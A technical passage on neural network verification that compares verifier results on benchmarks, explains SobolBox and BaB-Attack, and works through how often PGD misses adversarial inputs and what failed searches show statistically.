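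These totals are hard to compare, because the tools entered different numbers of benchmarks and one benchmark dominates the count. The safeNLP queries supplied 662 of the winner's 1,182 counterexamples. The table separates them from the rest, using the counts that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Tool | Benchmarks | Counterexamples | On safeNLP | On all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 24 | 1,182 | 662 | 520 |
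| SuperSimple | 17 | 1,007 | 662 | 345 |
| NNV | 19 | 963 | 645 | 318 |
| SobolBox | 11 | 355 | 203 | 152 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner overall, but only 66% as many outside safeNLP. Of the 175 counterexamples it lacked, 45 come from SoundnessBench, whose designers chose errors that PGD fails to find. Others may come from benchmarks where SuperSimple has no results.

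The number of counterexamples a tool finds depends much more on which benchmarks it enters than on how many, so dividing by the number of benchmarks would not make the comparison fair. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, entered 11 benchmarks, the same number as SobolBox, and found 1,022 counterexamples. The fairest comparison is on queries that both tools attempted. On safeNLP, SobolBox found fewer than a third of the counterexamples that PGD found.

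### How SobolBox searches

SobolBox needs only the network's outputs, so it can test any classifier that it can run. It works in four steps:

1. It spreads points through the box using a Sobol sequence, which covers a region more evenly than random points do. If the network gets one of them wrong, the search ends.
2. It picks the regions where the sampled outputs were highest or lowest and searches them for more extreme values. It combines particle swarm optimization, in which a group of points drifts towards the best ones found so far, with a local method called L-BFGS-B.
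3. It tests the extreme points it has found and then searches around them with Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only the predicted class.
4. If it still has no counterexample, it compares the range of outputs it has seen with the property. It answers "safe" if that range excludes a violation and "unknown" if the comparison is inconclusive.

Spacing the points evenly can help when there are few features. The first 32 points of a standard Sobol sequence, scaled to the two-feature classifier's box, include one adversarial input, (0.4375, −0.3125), with a margin of −0.026. Thirty-two random points would include one about 37% of the time. The Sobol result is partly luck, since a rhombus elsewhere in the box might have fallen between the points.

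Searching without gradients takes more computation as the number of features grows. A tool with access only to the network's outputs can estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and running the network again, which takes 31 runs for the 30 features of a safeNLP query. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs. This difference probably explains part of SobolBox's poor result on safeNLP. SobolBox also returns "unknown" if more than 21,201 features can vary, because that is the limit of its Sobol generator.

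The "safe" answers in step 4 are unsound, but they have a fairly good record. In 2026, the organisers counted 204 of them as correct and gave SobolBox only two penalties in total. Some of the 204 may be wrong, because an undetected error also counts as correct.

SobolBox also doesn't answer "safe" every time its search fails. It missed 459 of the 662 unsafe safeNLP boxes, and it would have received far more than two penalties if it had called them safe.

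### Adversarial inputs that PGD misses

To measure how often PGD misses, researchers need to know which boxes are unsafe. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found out with an exact solver. A mixed integer program is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU unit that may switch gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

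y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The program therefore describes the network exactly, so the method is complete.

Tjeng and colleagues ran this on the MNIST test images. For four networks of the same design, the solver settled every image. Each network had training intended to make it withstand the change in its row, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The middle columns give percentages of all test images:

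| Allowed change | Wrong from the start | Unsafe, PGD succeeds | Unsafe, PGD fails | Share of unsafe boxes PGD misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 2.22% | 0.27% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 5.31% | 1.14% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 11.30% | 3.09% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 13.09% | 9.76% | 43% |

The published error rates in the last row are 39.22% with PGD and 48.98% with the solver. Both include images that the network gets wrong without any attack, so comparing them understates how much PGD misses. Among the remaining images, PGD missed 43% of the unsafe boxes. The solver was not especially slow, averaging about five seconds per image for this network.

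PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial input was near the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the limit of the box. Tjeng and colleagues had expected this, because when the closest one is far away, usually less of the box is adversarial and fewer starting points lead there. They ran PGD from one random start per image, so restarts would probably have found some of the adversarial inputs it missed.

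They also warn that someone could exploit the pattern by training a network so that its adversarial inputs lie just inside the edge of the box. Such a network would look robust to PGD but still be unsafe.

PGD also missed an adversarial input for the handwritten eight that Gowal and colleagues attacked. In their results, they counted an image as unsafe if their solver could not settle it. This can only understate a network's robustness, whereas counting PGD's failures as safe overstates it.

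*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* tested an attack based on semidefinite programming. Finding the worst input for a network with one hidden layer is hard because the problem involves products of unknown numbers. The attack replaces each unknown number with a vector and each product of two numbers with the dot product of their vectors, which gives an easier problem that a solver can handle efficiently. It then turns the vectors back into numbers using random draws, repeats this step many times, and keeps the worst input it finds.

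The test network had 1,024 hidden units and was adversarially trained, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The new attack succeeded on 244 (about 30%) of 800 random MNIST images on which PGD had failed, and on 297 of 300 images on which PGD had worked. To save time, it targeted only the class with the second-highest score, so trying every class might have led to success on more of the images where PGD had failed. Solving one program took about 200 seconds, or roughly 44 hours for the 800 images.

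### Searching over unit states

These early comparisons don't show how much a stronger gradient search would miss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps from 500 random starts, and then AutoAttack. They excluded every image on which an attack succeeded or a verifier proved the box safe. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, 3,200 images remained undecided, which they call hard instances. These resemble the cases a user faces when a verifier returns "unknown" and PGD finds no adversarial input.

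BaB-Attack searches over which ReLU units are active instead of over the features. The two-feature classifier shows why this can work. If h1 and h3 are active and h2 and h4 are not, then x1 is at least 0.35, x2 is at least −0.3, and the margin is x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.32. Linear programming finds the lowest margin in this region, −0.12 at (0.35, −0.3), without requiring a choice of step size.

A network with N units can have up to 2^N such pieces, so BaB-Attack needs guidance. It first uses PGD to collect near misses, which are inputs with a small positive margin. Two searches then run at the same time:

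- The top-down search splits on several units at once and computes a lower bound for each part on a graphics processor. It drops the parts that the bound proves safe and chooses among the others at random, with weights of exp(−0.1 × bound). A part with a bound of −5 is therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen first as one with a bound of −1. An exact solver searches the most promising parts.
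- The bottom-up search starts at a near miss, keeps most of its units in their current state, and lets an exact solver change the rest.

Both searches use the near misses to choose which units to fix. Suppose there are 100 near misses. If a unit is active in 95 of them, the top-down search can treat it as active in an adversarial input too. If a unit is active in only 60, its state is inconsistent across the near misses, so the bottom-up search leaves it free.

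The table compares BaB-Attack with a standard solver working on the whole mixed integer program. Both had eight processor cores and up to an hour per image:

| Network | Hard images | Found by solver | Found by BaB-Attack | Mean time, solver | Mean time, BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 20 | 66 s | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 s | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 3 | 989 s | 55 s |
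| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 1 | 867 s | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 s | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 938 s | 66 s |

BaB-Attack found adversarial inputs for 88 of the 3,200 images, and the solver found them for 56. The mean times leave out timeouts, so for three of the networks they cover different sets of images. Most of the gain on MNIST B came from the bottom-up search. The top-down search alone found 6 adversarial inputs, and adding the bottom-up search raised this to 31.

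Six other attacks that search over the features did much worse on the same images. The best of them, Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches, found 7. But it ran for only about 12 seconds per image, so the comparison does not show how many it would find given as much time as BaB-Attack.

The search added only 88 images to the 13,430 on which PGD or AutoAttack had already succeeded. The earlier attacks missed between 0.7% of the unsafe boxes, if all the other hard images are safe, and 19%, if all of them are unsafe. A stronger attack can only raise the lower figure.

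BaB-Attack's success rate also varied greatly by network. It succeeded on 43% of the hard images for MNIST A but on less than 1% for CIFAR-10 D and E. It makes sense to run it after PGD has failed, on networks small enough for a verifier to handle. Zhang says in a talk on the method, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, that alpha-beta-CROWN now includes it.

### What failed random samples show

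Random sampling is a weak search, but its failures are easy to interpret. If adversarial inputs fill a share v of the box, the chance that n independent, uniformly random points include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − v)^n.

In the two-feature classifier, the share of the box filled by adversarial inputs, v, is 1.44%. The chance that at least one of n random points is adversarial passes 95% at n = 207, since 0.9856^207 is just under 0.05. So if 207 random points in some other box are all classified correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that adversarial inputs fill less than 1.44% of it. For larger samples, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so after a million correct answers, the share is probably below three in a million.

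The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the chance that the box is safe, which also depends on how likely the box was to be unsafe before the test. No number of samples can bring the limit on v down to zero.

If the system received inputs at random from the box, v would be its error rate, so a small limit on volume would be reassuring. That limit is little reassurance against someone who looks for bad inputs.

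It also says little when there are many features. Suppose that the adversarial inputs fill a sub-box whose sides are half as long as those of the whole box:

| Features | Share of the box | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 3.2 billion |
| 784 | about 10^−236 | about 3 × 10^236 |

For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, sampling would practically never find a region that spans half of every feature's range. Even a sub-box with sides nine-tenths as long as those of the box being searched would take up only about 10^−36 of its volume.

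### What failed PGD runs show

The sampling formula requires independent points, so it applies to PGD's random starting points but not to the points PGD visits after them. A thousand runs of 100 steps test 100,000 points, but each point within a run depends on the one before, and the runs converge on the same few local minima.

Failed restarts therefore support a different statement. Let q be the share of the box from which PGD reaches an adversarial input. Tjeng and colleagues call this region the basin of attraction of the adversarial inputs. If all n random starts fail, the same calculation gives a limit on q:

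| Failed starts | 95% limit on q |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten failures, as with Gowal and colleagues' eight, are quite compatible with a search that succeeds from one start in four.

The value of q depends partly on how the search moves, so a low q does not mean there are few adversarial inputs. In the two-feature classifier, q is 11.5% with steps of 0.5 and 100% with steps of 0.1, while the rhombus fills 1.44% of the box in both cases.

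PGD does much better than random sampling here, but not always. For example, a classifier with a single feature between 0 and 1 could have a margin that is −0.5 at 0, rises in a straight line to 0.5 at 0.002, and then falls slowly to 0.2 at 1. Every input below 0.001 is adversarial, but from any start above 0.002 the gradient leads PGD to 1, where the classifier is right. Only 0.2% of starts succeed, so 500 restarts would all fail about 37% of the time. Checking the two vertices would immediately find the adversarial input at 0, so it makes sense to combine searches that fail in different ways.

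The user needs PGD's record on similar networks to judge how likely a box is to be unsafe after PGD has found no adversarial input in it. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, 0.3% of the images on which PGD failed were unsafe at an allowed change of 0.1, and 16% at 0.4. In the semidefinite programming experiment, the figure was at least 30%. A failed PGD search can therefore be much stronger evidence of safety for one network than for another.

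### What to record after a failed search

"No counterexample found" means little without the details of the search. Besides the time limit and the hardware, the record should include:

- the number of points tried and how the search chose them, since only independent random points support a statement about volume
- the number of restarts, with the step size and the number of steps in each run
- whether the search used its full time limit or stopped early
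- the share of the box that a verifier proved safe, and which verifier it was
- the lowest margin found and the input that produced it

The last item lets someone else continue the search from near misses, which is how BaB-Attack made most of its gains on MNIST B. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also use the lowest margin to compare attacks on images where every attack fails.

The share proved safe matters because it makes sampling more informative. In the two-feature classifier, three proofs cover 87.5% of the box and leave only [0, 0.5] × [−1, 0], which contains the whole rhombus. The rhombus fills 11.5% of this remainder, so 25 random points there have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Reaching the same chance by sampling the whole box would take 207 points.

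However, a large proved share alone is no more reassuring than a small limit on volume. In this example, the unproved 12.5% contains every adversarial input. But when a splitting search finishes, its bounds cover the whole box. The search proves the box safe or, in a delta-complete tool such as Charon, may return an input whose margin is at most δ.
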